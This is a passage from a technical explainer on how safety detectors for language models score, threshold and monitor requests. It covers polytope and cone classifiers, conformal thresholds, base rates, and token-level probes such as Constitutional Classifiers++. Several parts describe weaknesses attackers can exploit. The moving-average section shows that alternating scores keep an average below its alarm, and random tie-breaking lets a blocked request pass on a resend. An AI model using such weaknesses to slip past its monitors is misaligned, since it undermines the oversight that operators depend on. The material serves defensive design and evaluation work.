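The worked example shows another way that angles can fail. The benign examples vary most along the first axis, so c = (1, 0), and their angles are about 27° and 153°, with an average of 90° and a standard deviation of 63°. A, at 0°, is 1.4 standard deviations from the average. B, at exactly 90°, gets the lowest possible score even though no benign example points in that direction, because angles are measured from the origin and the benign examples surround it. The angle from the benign centre is undefined, since a centre at (0, 0) has no direction. An operator who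 subtracts the benign average from every vector before computing angles will have the same problem.

### Why three measures can give one ordering

Scaling vectors to length one makes the dot product equal to the cosine. Call their shared value s. The squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors, u and v, is

‖u − v‖² = (u − v) · (u − v) = u · u − 2(u · v) + v · v = 1 − 2s + 1 = 2 − 2s

As s rises, the squared distance falls, so ranking requests by closeness to a fixed reference gives the same order whichever measure the operator uses. Now suppose a system adds the three together with positive weights p, q and r, subtracting the distance because a small distance means that two vectors are close:

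p·s + q·s − r(2 − 2s) = (p + q + 2r)s − 2r

The combined score is a positive number times the cosine s, minus a constant. It therefore ranks requests in the same order as s alone, and any cut-off on it matches some cut-off on s. Researchers have nevertheless run experiments on combinations of the three.

Scaled to length one, A becomes (1, 0) and B becomes (0, 1). Their cosines with the reference (0.6, 0.8) are 0.6 and 0.8, and their squared distances from it are 0.8 and 0.4. With all three weights equal to 1, the combined scores are 0.4 and 1.2, and B is closer on every measure. If the squared distance is added instead of subtracted, the score can fail to distinguish requests. For example, the cosine plus half the squared distance is exactly 1 for A, B and every other request.

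Scaling also discards length. The points (4, 0) and (0.1, 0) both become (1, 0), although the first is far from the benign centre and the second is very close to it. If length carries information about permission, the operator has to keep it as a separate number. The identity applies to only one pair of vectors at a time, so distances to different references, or from different encoders, can still add information.

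### Nearest neighbours

A request's distance can also be measured from the nearest benign example instead of from the average of all of them. A is √5, or about 2.24, from its nearest benign example, and B is √8, or about 2.83. The centre (0, 0) is the most typical point under measures based on the centre, but no benign example lies there, and the nearest one is as far away as A's.

Measuring the distance to the nearest permitted example suits a permitted region made of separate clusters, such as an agent allowed to handle payroll and book travel but nothing in between. The system has to store the examples and search them for every request. A single bad example also lets through any request near it. Averaging the distances to several neighbours reduces that risk, but it makes rare, legitimate requests look more unusual.

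*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* uses ranks instead of raw distances. Its detector compares a prompt with a fixed bank of reference prompts and records how the nearest benign ones rank by distance at each layer. A second program, fitted only to benign prompts, flags unusual sequences of ranks. The idea is that a jailbreak starts near malicious requests and moves closer to benign ones in later layers, while a benign prompt has benign neighbours throughout. An advantage of ranks is that they don't change if a layer stretches every distance by the same factor.

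On Llama2-7B, the detector caught 95 per cent of jailbreaks. It also flagged 5 per cent of ordinary benign prompts and 2 per cent of the OR-Bench prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless.

### The Safety Polytope

A polytope is a region with several flat faces, or facets. Each facet k has a direction φ_k and a limit ξ_k, and a point z is permitted only if φ_k · z ≤ ξ_k for every facet. In the worked example, the limits are x₁ ≤ 3 and x₂ ≤ 3.5. Point A exceeds the first limit by 1. Point B is 3 below the first limit and 0.5 below the second, so its margin is the smaller value, 0.5.

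When every φ_k has length one, the largest value of φ_k · z − ξ_k is the signed distance for any point inside the region. For a point outside near a corner, it can be less than the true distance. For example, the point (4, 4.5) exceeds both limits by 1, so the largest value is 1, but the nearest permitted point is the corner at (3, 3.5), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 away.

A polytope suits a policy made of several prohibitions, where breaking any one is enough to forbid a request. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, train one inside a language model and call it the Safety Polytope. A small added layer, the concept encoder, first turns each activation into a vector f of 16,384 numbers, most of which should be zero. Training then adjusts the encoder, the facets and their limits to minimise

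Σ_safe Σ_k [κ + φ_k · f − ξ_k]₊ + Σ_unsafe [κ − φ_j · f + ξ_j]₊ + penalties

The brackets with a plus sign count negative values as zero, and κ is a margin. The first sum is zero only if every safe example is inside every facet by at least κ. In the second sum, j is the one facet assigned to each unsafe example, and the term for that example is zero only if the example is outside facet j by at least κ. The penalties discourage large weights and features that are active too often.

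Suppose κ = 1, B is labelled safe, and A is labelled unsafe and assigned to the first facet. A contributes 1 − 4 + 3 = 0, because it is outside by the full margin. B contributes 1 + 3 − 3.5 = 0.5 for the second facet, because it is inside by only half the margin. Training would therefore tend to move the second facet outwards.

The training program first assigns each unsafe example to the facet it violates most. It then randomly moves some examples to other facets they also violate, to avoid relying on a single facet. Many facets still went almost unused.

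The facets that were used became partly specialised. The researchers trained a polytope on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm, without giving it the categories. They hid the words around negative terms and measured how each facet's response changed. One facet reacted mostly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. Without the concept encoder, the facets were much less distinct, and one was strongly associated with eight categories. An operator could use the violated facet as a clue to why the system flagged something, but somebody has to check what each facet stands for, because its meaning wasn't chosen in advance.

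To correct an unsafe state, the system looks for the activation inside the polytope that is closest to the original, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes in every entry. In the worked example, A would move to (3, 0) and B would stay where it is. The real system approximates this search with 100 small adjustments that balance the size of the change against any remaining violation. The formula also has a term that favors moving deeper inside, with a weight of 0 for one model and 5,000 for another. The corrected state may therefore be farther inside than necessary, or still slightly outside.

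Chen and colleagues compared the polytope with an ordinary neural classifier of the same size. They used each to classify activations and then to guide the same kind of correction under nine kinds of attack.

| Model | Accuracy, polytope | Accuracy, classifier | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, polytope | Attack success, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 97.3% | 12.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
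| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 92.9% | 55.8% | 3.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% | 27.6% | 11.8% | 16.4% |

On all three models, the classifier was more accurate than the polytope but worse at guiding the correction. A classifier only has to put examples on the right side of its boundary, while correcting a state also requires a sensible direction back. The polytope's simple geometry seems to provide a better direction. An operator who wants to change a model's states should test the correction, because accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works.

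Nearly all of the remaining 11.8 per cent on Qwen2 comes from one attack, which still succeeded every time. The other eight averaged 0.8 per cent.

The low attack rates have some less welcome explanations. Under many attacks, Ministral produced incoherent text, which is harmless but not useful. The polytope also appears to exclude a good deal of harmless material, counting it as unsafe. When the researchers had Ministral say "Sorry" whenever a state fell outside the polytope, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent. When they corrected the states instead, the score was 63.3 per cent, so the model could evidently still answer exam questions after its states had been moved.

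### Two planes per harm, and cones

The Safety Polytope's defence improved until it had 20 to 30 facets. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate region for each category of harm in BeaverTails and found that two planes were usually enough. They replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an activation into a long list of features, most of them zero, and can rebuild the original from that list. They then clustered the unsafe examples and started with one plane per cluster.

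On the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, this gave two planes for 12 of the 13 categories with results, at 95 to 99 per cent accuracy. That is impressive for such a simple boundary, but the clustering set the number of planes, so the result is weak evidence that a third would never help. On a smaller model, two planes sometimes did worse. For child abuse, they were 83 per cent accurate, compared with 93 per cent for five planes with random starting positions. The reduction in planes is also smaller than it looks, because checking all 14 categories takes at least 28, and the version that covered every category in a single model used 36, more than the original polytope.

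Uehara and colleagues also replaced the planes with cones. Each cone encloses forbidden vectors, and everything outside all the cones is permitted. A cone has a tip a, an axis φ of length one and an angle α between the axis and its surface. The score is

s(z) = (z − a) · φ − ‖z − a‖ cos α

A positive score means that the vector is inside the forbidden cone. At α = 90° the cosine is 0 and the cone becomes a half-space. The half-space in the worked example has axis (0.6, 0.8), and both A and B were 0.4 from its boundary, on the forbidden side. If we put the cone's tip on that boundary at (1.2, 1.6) and narrow the angle to 80°, A scores 0.4 − 3.22 × 0.174 = −0.16 and B scores 0.4 − 1.84 × 0.174 = 0.08. A is now permitted and B is still forbidden, because A is at a larger angle from the axis.

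The cone score always has the correct sign, but it only approximates the distance. In this example, the score and the distance agree to two decimal places because the cone is nearly flat. For a cone of 50°, about the narrowest that training produced for any category, a point on the axis at distance r from the tip scores 0.36r but is 0.77r from the cone's surface.

Cones suit forbidden examples that fan out around a common direction, but are harder to train than planes. If the axis starts out badly placed, training widens the cone to compensate, and a wide cone gives little guidance for moving the axis. The researchers therefore trained the axis first, then the angle, then both together. On one model, this raised accuracy for the worst category from 54 per cent to at least 93 per cent.

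In the single model for all 14 categories, cones reached 95.6 per cent accuracy and the polytope 94.0. Part of that gap comes from scaling rather than shape. The program divided each cone's axis by its length but left the polytope's directions unscaled, with lengths from 4.9 to 17.3. A raw violation of 1 was therefore a distance of 0.20 at one facet of the polytope and 0.06 at another. Cylinders, whose axes were also scaled, reached 95.0 per cent even though most of their radii shrank to zero in training, which left little more than pairs of flat planes. Scaling may therefore account for more of the improvement than the cone's shape, although the researchers didn't test a polytope with scaled directions.

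These accuracies come from held-out BeaverTails examples, with no attacks. The polytope version did much worse on a separate set of 482 prompts. Compared with Qwen2-1.5B with no added defence, it raised the share of harmful prompts blocked by 1.7 percentage points, from 82.4 to 84.1 per cent, but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed by 7.2 points, from 96.5 to 89.3 per cent.

### Severity, probability and units

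Even a correctly computed distance may not measure how harmful a request is, because the labels used in training usually record only whether an example is forbidden. A request at 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a request at 2. The Safety Polytope's training formula stops penalising an unsafe example once it is outside its facet by the margin κ, so a request for help with shoplifting and a request for help with a nerve agent can both satisfy the formula at the same distance. If one ends up farther out, the cause may be its wording or how common its topic was in the data. An operator who wants to respond to severity needs examples graded by severity, or a separate rule for the worst categories.

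Distance isn't a probability of harm either. If benign vectors follow a bell curve in each direction, 13.5 per cent of them lie at least as far out as A in Mahalanobis distance and 1.1 per cent at least as far as B. Those figures cover only benign requests, and the chance that B is harmful also depends on what share of harmful requests lie that far out and how common harmful requests are overall. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that harmful prompts typically reach a cosine of about 0.4 or more with a learned harm direction in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, while benign prompts average near 0. A cosine of 0.4 in those layers is therefore a strong signal of harm, but it doesn't mean a 40 per cent chance of harm. In the first eight layers or so, even harmful prompts have cosines near 0.

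The units also change from one encoder to another. Chen and colleagues set the margin κ to 60 for Llama2, 30 for Qwen2 and 5 for Ministral, so a violation of 10 would be one sixth of the margin for Llama2 and twice the margin for Ministral. Mahalanobis distance is measured in standard deviations, but its scale still depends on the encoder because it grows with the number of entries in the vector. With two entries, a distance of 3 is unusually large. With 4,096 entries that vary independently, a typical benign vector is about 64 from the centre, and a vector at 3 would be extremely close to it.

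## Setting the threshold

The operator must pick a threshold to turn a distance into a decision. The threshold determines how many legitimate users the system stops for each harmful request it catches.

### Detection at a low false-positive rate

Llorente-Saguer measured how many harmful prompts several detectors caught when each flagged 1 per cent of benign ones. The first two rows are averages over the twelve small models.

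| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Direction fitted with Soft-AUC | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |

The two directions have similar AUROCs, but one catches 9 percentage points more harmful prompts than the other. ShieldGemma, the Google classifier with the low detection rate mentioned earlier, is only 0.043 below the better direction in AUROC.

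This can happen because AUROC is the area under a curve that plots TPR against FPR, both from 0 to 1. The part of the curve where the FPR is below 1 per cent covers a strip only 0.01 wide, so it can add at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that caught nothing at those FPRs and everything at higher ones would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

The detection rate also depends on which benign prompts set the threshold. ShieldGemma caught 80 to 95 per cent of harmful prompts when the benign prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions, but only 15 to 31 per cent when the benign prompts were the safe, alarming-sounding ones from XSTest. An operator whose users often ask about crime, medicine or security should expect results nearer the second range.

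These figures are also imprecise, because the test set had only 750 benign prompts and the seven or eight with the highest scores determine where the 1 per cent threshold falls. For one version of Qwen2.5, the estimated detection rate was 71.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 45.5 to 84.0. Llorente-Saguer also set each threshold using the same prompts used to measure detection, whereas an operator has to set one before live requests arrive.

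### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. At an FPR of 1 per cent and a TPR of 79.7 per cent, the detector raises about 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is true. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, the share of alarms that are true is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

A higher detection rate hardly helps if the false positive rate (FPR) stays the same. WildGuard's detection rate of 99.6 per cent would add 20 true alarms a day, but there would still be 9,999 false ones.

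For half of all alarms to be true, there must also be about 80 false alarms a day, which means an FPR of 79.7/999,900, or about 0.008 per cent. That is optimistic, because it assumes the TPR stays at 79.7 per cent at a much stricter threshold. If the TPR fell to 40 per cent, the FPR would have to be 0.004 per cent.

An operator needs a large benign sample to show that a detector is this good. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent benign requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the FPR is below p, the operator needs that chance to be at most 5 per cent, which requires n ≈ 3/p. For an FPR below 0.01 per cent, the operator needs about 30,000 benign requests with no false alarms, or about 47,000 with one. Testing 750 benign prompts with no false alarms would support only an FPR below 0.4 per cent, which still allows 4,000 false alarms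 a day.

The sample should come from the service's own traffic, but at this base rate 30,000 live requests would include about 3 harmful ones, so someone has to read every flagged request before counting it as a false alarm.

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful examples than live traffic, which hides the problem. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as detectors of spam and phishing email. On a test set in which about half the emails were malicious, 99.2 per cent of the emails flagged by BERT, a small model fine-tuned for the task, were malicious. With a malicious share of 2 per cent, the figure fell to 70.7 per cent for the same model and threshold.

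### Minimising expected cost

One way to choose a threshold is to weight each kind of error by its severity and minimise the weighted total. At the operating point above, blocking every flagged request prevents about 80 harmful answers and refuses 9,999 legitimate users. This is better than having no filter only if a harmful answer is more than about 125 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

The choice between thresholds works the same way. Bista and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that each email was phishing, and measured its errors at several thresholds. The table applies three of these thresholds to 10,000 emails, 200 of them malicious, and gives each false alarm a weight of 1.

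| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total if a miss costs 1 | Total if a miss costs 10 | Total if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 54 | 74 | 560 | 5,420 |
| Middle | 78 | 25 | 103 | 328 | 2,578 |
| Loose | 588 | 6 | 594 | 648 | 1,188 |

The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The strict threshold is best if a miss is less than twice as bad, the loose one if it is more than about 27 times as bad, and the middle one in between. An operator who picks the middle threshold without discussing this comparison has still implied that a miss is between 2 and about 27 times as bad as a false alarm.

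If the detector gives an accurate probability of harm for each request, the operator can skip the table. Blocking is worthwhile when

probability of harm > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 100 times as much, the system should block anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being harmful.

Few detectors give such a probability. Reflex-Guard was trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and it blocks at a probability of 0.25. If that probability is accurate for the training mix, the odds that a prompt at the threshold is harmful are 1 to 3. When only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 30,000. Blocking a request at the threshold would then make sense only if missing one harmful request did at least as much damage as about 30,000 wrongful refusals.

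Operators can calibrate probabilities by correcting them against outcomes on labelled data. Calibration matters most for requests close to the threshold. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) audited image generators in *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* and found that errors in the estimated probability could change the action taken near a policy boundary. Their correction, fitted to several kinds of prompt together, made probabilities more reliable on held-out data. They don't claim that a correction fitted only to standard prompts would work on disguised ones.

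### Fixing the false-positive rate

Operators often can't say how much harm a miss does, but they do know how many false alarms they can handle. If a system receives a million requests a day and reviewers can read 500 alarms, the FPR can be at most about 0.05 per cent. The operator sets each detector's threshold to meet that limit and then chooses the detector with the highest TPR.

This method needs only benign examples to set the threshold. That is a practical advantage because benign examples are plentiful, while harmful ones are scarcer and change as attackers try new methods. The operator uses harmful examples only to compare detectors.

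The obvious way to set the threshold is to fix it at the score that 1 per cent of benign validation examples exceed. When Bista and colleagues did this for three models, the false positive rate on new emails was 0.8 per cent for BERT, 1.5 per cent for GPT-4o and 4.0 per cent for Claude.

They attribute the difference to coarse scores. BERT produced 1,176 distinct values, but Claude produced 11 and GPT-4o 10, because both tend to answer with round numbers such as 0.9. Chance is unlikely to explain Claude's result, because a threshold that really flags 4 per cent of legitimate emails should flag about 68 of the 1,705 in the validation set, and the target allows only 17. The 99th percentile probably fell on a score that many emails shared, so the rule flagged all of them. Two standard ways of recalibrating the scores made no difference for Claude or GPT-4o, since neither method can separate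 emails that share a score.

### A conformal threshold

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. For a filter with a target FPR of α, it works as follows:

1. Finish building the detector and stop changing it.
2. Score n benign requests that played no part in building it.
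3. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Use the kth smallest score as the threshold, and flag any request that scores higher.

With 999 benign scores and a target of 1 per cent, k = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. When a new benign request is ranked with the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The system flags it only if its score is among the 10 highest, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1 per cent.

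A conformal p-value expresses the same rule for one request at a time:

p = (1 + number of benign scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The system flags the request if p is at most α. A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1 per cent of benign requests score at least as high as this one. It does not mean that the request has a 1 per cent chance of being benign.

*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) states the guarantee with both an upper and a lower bound. For a filter whose scores don't tie, these bounds put the average FPR between α − 1/(n + 1) and α. The paper uses the quantile to decide which of a model's factual claims to keep. In robotics, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the quantile to decide when a backup controller should take over from a robot that is likely to spill a bottle.

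The guarantee holds on average over all the benign samples the operator might have drawn, so any one sample may give a threshold whose true FPR exceeds the target. For a target of 0.01 per cent, the formula gives a usable threshold from 9,999 benign scores by taking the highest one. But there is a 37 per cent chance that this threshold's true FPR is above 0.01 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 30,000 scores, the same number as before.

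Bista and colleagues saw this variation with BERT at a target FPR of 1 per cent. The average FPR was 0.6 per cent whatever the size of the benign sample, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 examples to 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend collecting at least 1,000 benign examples and having people review everything until then. A much lower target FPR would require far more examples.

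| Model | Distinct scores | Validation threshold: FPR | Validation threshold: TPR | Conformal threshold: FPR | Conformal threshold: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the 1 per cent target for all three models, but lost a third of the detections for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had so few distinct scores that the next threshold down would have exceeded the target, so the method stopped at 0.1 per cent. The method only selects one of the thresholds already available and doesn't improve the ranking of emails. A validation threshold that handled ties more carefully might have done as well.

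Finer scores helped more. When the researchers let GPT-4o's answers vary and averaged three of them, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 for a single varied answer to 105, and the TPR rose from 28.5 to 73.2 per cent at an FPR of about 0.5 per cent. Breaking ties at random raised the TPR to 80.0 per cent, but 17.2 per cent of decisions then depended on the random draw, so a user whose request was blocked could send it again and get through.

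Bista and colleagues tested email, so their results are indirect evidence about filters for harmful prompts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists 2025 work that applies conformal methods more directly to language-model safety. Examples include Chen and colleagues' work on limiting the worst toxic outputs and Jung and colleagues' work on passing a case to a stronger judge when a weaker one is unsure.

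### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee requires the benign calibration requests and the new benign request to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the joint distribution of their scores. Independent draws from the same unchanging source meet this condition. Live traffic usually meets it only approximately.

The simplest violation is a change in where the data come from. When Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold on legitimate emails from the company Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, the FPR was 2.1 per cent instead of 1. Claude's FPR stayed below 1 per cent whichever collection was used to set the threshold, so a change of source doesn't always cause this problem. A detector's threshold therefore needs to be tested on each new dataset.

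If the calibration set contains only requests that an earlier filter let through, it will lack the benign requests that filter blocked. The new threshold will then be too low and will flag too many benign requests. Attackers can raise the threshold by slipping high-scoring examples into the benign set, which lets more harmful requests through. After any change to the model, its prompt or the encoder, the operator has to score a fresh benign set and recalculate the threshold.

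Small shifts in benign traffic matter most when the target FPR is low. A shift that changes the probability of any event by at most ε can raise the FPR from α to as much as α + ε. Suppose the target is 0.01 per cent and 0.1 per cent of benign traffic changes to a new kind that always scores above the threshold. The FPR rises to about 0.11 per cent, and the service with a million requests a day gets about 1,100 false alarms a day instead of 100.

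A related method, Conformal Decision Theory, does not need exchangeability. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, it controls long-run risk without assumptions about the distribution. It adjusts its caution as results come in, so the operator must find out which decisions were wrong. Risk can also be high for a while before the average settles.

None of these methods guarantees a detection rate. If attackers find wording that scores low, the true positive rate can fall to zero while the false positive rate stays on target.

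### Pass, look again or block

With two thresholds instead of one, the system can pass requests with low scores, block those with high scores and examine the rest more closely. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a wrongful block, 100 to a miss and 0.1 to a second look, which always gives the right answer. If a request has probability q of being harmful, the expected loss is 100q for passing it, 1 − q for blocking it and 0.1 for looking again. The second look has the lowest expected loss when q is between 0.001 and 0.9. Without that option, the system would have to block every request with q above about 0.01 to minimize expected loss, including many that are almost certainly harmless.

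A real second look also makes mistakes. Suppose a second detector examines the 9,999 benign and 80 harmful requests flagged by the first, wrongly flags 1 per cent of the benign ones and catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones. About 100 false alarms and 72 true ones remain, so 42 per cent of the alarms are true, compared with 0.8 per cent after the first detector alone. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both react to alarming words, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms, so it should use different evidence, such as the user's authority or the model's answer.

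Bista and colleagues define four outcomes by the conformal p-value. An email passes if p is above 0.10, goes to an analyst if p is between 0.01 and 0.10, and goes to a specialist if p is between 0.005 and 0.01. Below that, it is blocked, but staff can reverse the block. Under exchangeability, at most 10 per cent of legitimate emails fail to pass, and at most 0.5 per cent are blocked. On a service with a million requests a day, those limits would allow about 100,000 second looks and 5,000 wrongful blocks. The second look would have to be automatic and inexpensive, and the blocking threshold much stricter.

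### Several constraints at once

An agent usually has to satisfy several constraints, each with its own limit. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe a runtime-governance system called RiskGate that sorts each constraint into one of three regions. It first measures how much of the limit remains unused:

d = (limit − measured value) / limit

Here d is positive inside the permitted region and negative outside it, the reverse of the signed distance used so far. For each constraint, the agent is in the exterior if d ≤ 0, in the boundary region if 0 < d ≤ ε, where ε is a margin, and in the interior if d > ε. The agent's overall region is the worst one found for any constraint.

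The three constraints concern how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from normal (default margin 0.3), how much block rates differ between groups of users (0.05), and how stable the system's own threshold-setting is (0.5).

Marín and Chaudhary illustrate the scheme with an agent that screens loan applications. By the 500th application, the agent is blocking 38 per cent of applicants from a minority group and 12 per cent of everyone else. The difference is 0.26 and the limit is 0.25, so d = (0.25 − 0.26)/0.25 = −0.04. The agent satisfies the other two constraints, with scores of about 0.96 and 0.83. The worst-case rule uses the lowest of the three scores, so it puts the agent in the exterior. A weighted average would be 0.63, which would hide the violation behind the high scores on the other two constraints.

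The margin determines how much warning the operator gets. In the example, the difference grows steadily, and the agent enters the boundary region at about the 457th application and the exterior at about the 481st, which leaves the operator 24 applications to respond. With a margin of 0.3 instead of 0.05, the operator would have been warned about 144 applications before the violation, but would also have received more warnings for differences that never reached the limit. The example applies the equations to assumed numbers, and Marín and Chaudhary have not measured how RiskGate performs in use.

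These regions describe the agent's overall condition rather than one request, and RiskGate automatically tightens its thresholds when that condition falls in the exterior. An operator could apply the same scheme to single requests by passing those in the interior, reviewing those in the boundary region and blocking those in the exterior.

Under the worst-case rule, every added constraint is another chance of a false alarm. If a filter checks 14 categories of harm at an FPR of 1 per cent each, and the errors are independent, it flags 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13 per cent, of benign requests. RiskGate tracks drift through the outcomes of transactions and through the tools the agent calls. It allows each check an FPR of 0.5 per cent, to keep the combined FPR at or below 1 per cent. The same correction for 14 categories would allow each about 0.07 per cent, so each would catch fewer harmful requests.

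### Who should set the costs

RiskGate's default settings show how easily a policy choice can disappear into a table of parameters. Marín and Chaudhary say that they would rather accept false alarms than miss violations, and that missed fraud costs far more than a blocked legitimate transaction. But the algorithm that learns RiskGate's thresholds receives these rewards:

| | System blocks | System allows |
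|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Legitimate action | −2.0 | +0.5 |

The penalty for a false alarm is twice the penalty for a miss, which is the opposite of the stated aim. If the rewards for correct decisions count as well, blocking a harmful action instead of allowing it gains 2.5, as does allowing a legitimate action instead of blocking it. The two errors are then equally bad, so the best rule is to block only when harm is more likely than not, which still doesn't favour caution.

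Developers can measure how many legitimate users a detector refuses and how many harmful requests it misses at each threshold, but they have no technical way to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one harm. False alarms burden users and reviewers, while the victims of a missed request may have no connection with the service. A company that counts only its own losses will probably undervalue harm to outsiders.

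Whoever is accountable for the deployment should therefore choose the threshold, though a regulator may need to set a limit for severe harms. They should hear from the people affected by each kind of error and set separate ratios for different harms. Developers should show them what each available threshold would do in a day, such as stop 80 harmful requests and refuse 9,999 legitimate ones.

An overall FPR can also hide differences between groups. If 5 per cent of benign requests come from one group, and the system wrongly flags 10.5 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the rest, the overall rate is still 1 per cent. The conformal guarantee allows this because it covers benign requests as a whole. RiskGate compares groups, but its alert requires a gap of more than 25 percentage points, so it would not trigger if one group had a block rate of 36 per cent and everyone else had a rate of 12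 per cent.

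## Following the distance over a conversation or a run of actions

A model produces new activations at every token it writes, and an agent may take dozens of actions in one task, so the operator often has many scores instead of one. A single score can mislead. The word "anthrax" in a farmer's innocent question might push one token's score far past the threshold. Scoring each step separately would also miss the leak through a temporary file described earlier, because neither step looks bad alone.

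Checking every token also causes more false alarms, just as checking many categories of harm does. If each token in a benign 1,000-token response had an independent 0.01 per cent chance of a false alarm, the monitor would stop about 9.5 per cent of such responses. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real figure would be lower. The operator should still set the threshold using the highest score in each benign response, not the scores of individual tokens.

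### The moving average

A common remedy is an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the average so far:

s_t = a·z_t + (1 − a)·s_(t−1)

Here z_t is the new score, s_(t−1) is the previous average, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the new score counts. Suppose a = 0.2, the average starts at 0 and the threshold is 1.2.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
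| Spike: score | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Spike: average | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Steady: score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Steady: average | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.34 |

The spike never triggers an alarm, although its score is more than four times the threshold. The steady scores cross the threshold at the fifth step.

The drawback of averaging is that it delays the alarm. Four steps with a score of 2 go by before the alarm, and with a = 0.1 it would be eight. Some patterns never trigger an alarm. A steady score of 1 stays below the threshold however long it lasts, and an attacker who alternates between scores of 2 and 0 never pushes the average above about 1.11.

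Some monitors use a decaying total, s_t = γ·s_(t−1) + z_t, instead of an average. With γ = 0.8, this total is five times the moving average above, so a threshold of 6 on the total gives the same alarms. The total behaves differently only when γ = 1, which means nothing decays. Small deviations then eventually add up to an alarm, but so do the small scores in a long, harmless conversation.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

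*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token, a linear probe uses the activations from all layers to compute a logit, which is a raw score before conversion to a probability. The system averages these logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training and smooths them with a moving average in live use.

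The training data had one label per exchange, but the probe must score every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the error at each position by e^s, where s is the smoothed logit at that position, and scaled the weights to add up to one. If a harmful exchange has smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.8 per cent of the weight, so treating the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the weighted error. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the most suspicious position, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to block the rest of the response.

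The researchers tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract weapons information. Probes trained with both the smoothing and the weighting missed the fewest attacks, and those trained with neither missed the most.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −3 give −0.25, so a strongly negative logit from the classifier can outweigh a positive one from the probe. The probe's scores correlated less with this classifier's scores than another language-model classifier's did, so the probe and the classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes.

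The table compares this production system with three others the team tested. The last-generation system classifies prompts and responses separately, the exchange classifier evaluates them together, and the two-stage system first screens exchanges with a smaller language model.

| System | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
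| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Production, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The clearest gain is in compute use, which is about 40 times lower than for the exchange classifier and 8 times lower than for the two-stage system. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second classifier, and about 0.05 per cent of all exchanges ended in refusal. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the refusal rate is an upper limit on the false positive rate. On a service with a million requests a day, these rates would mean about 55,000 checks by the second classifier and 500 refusals.

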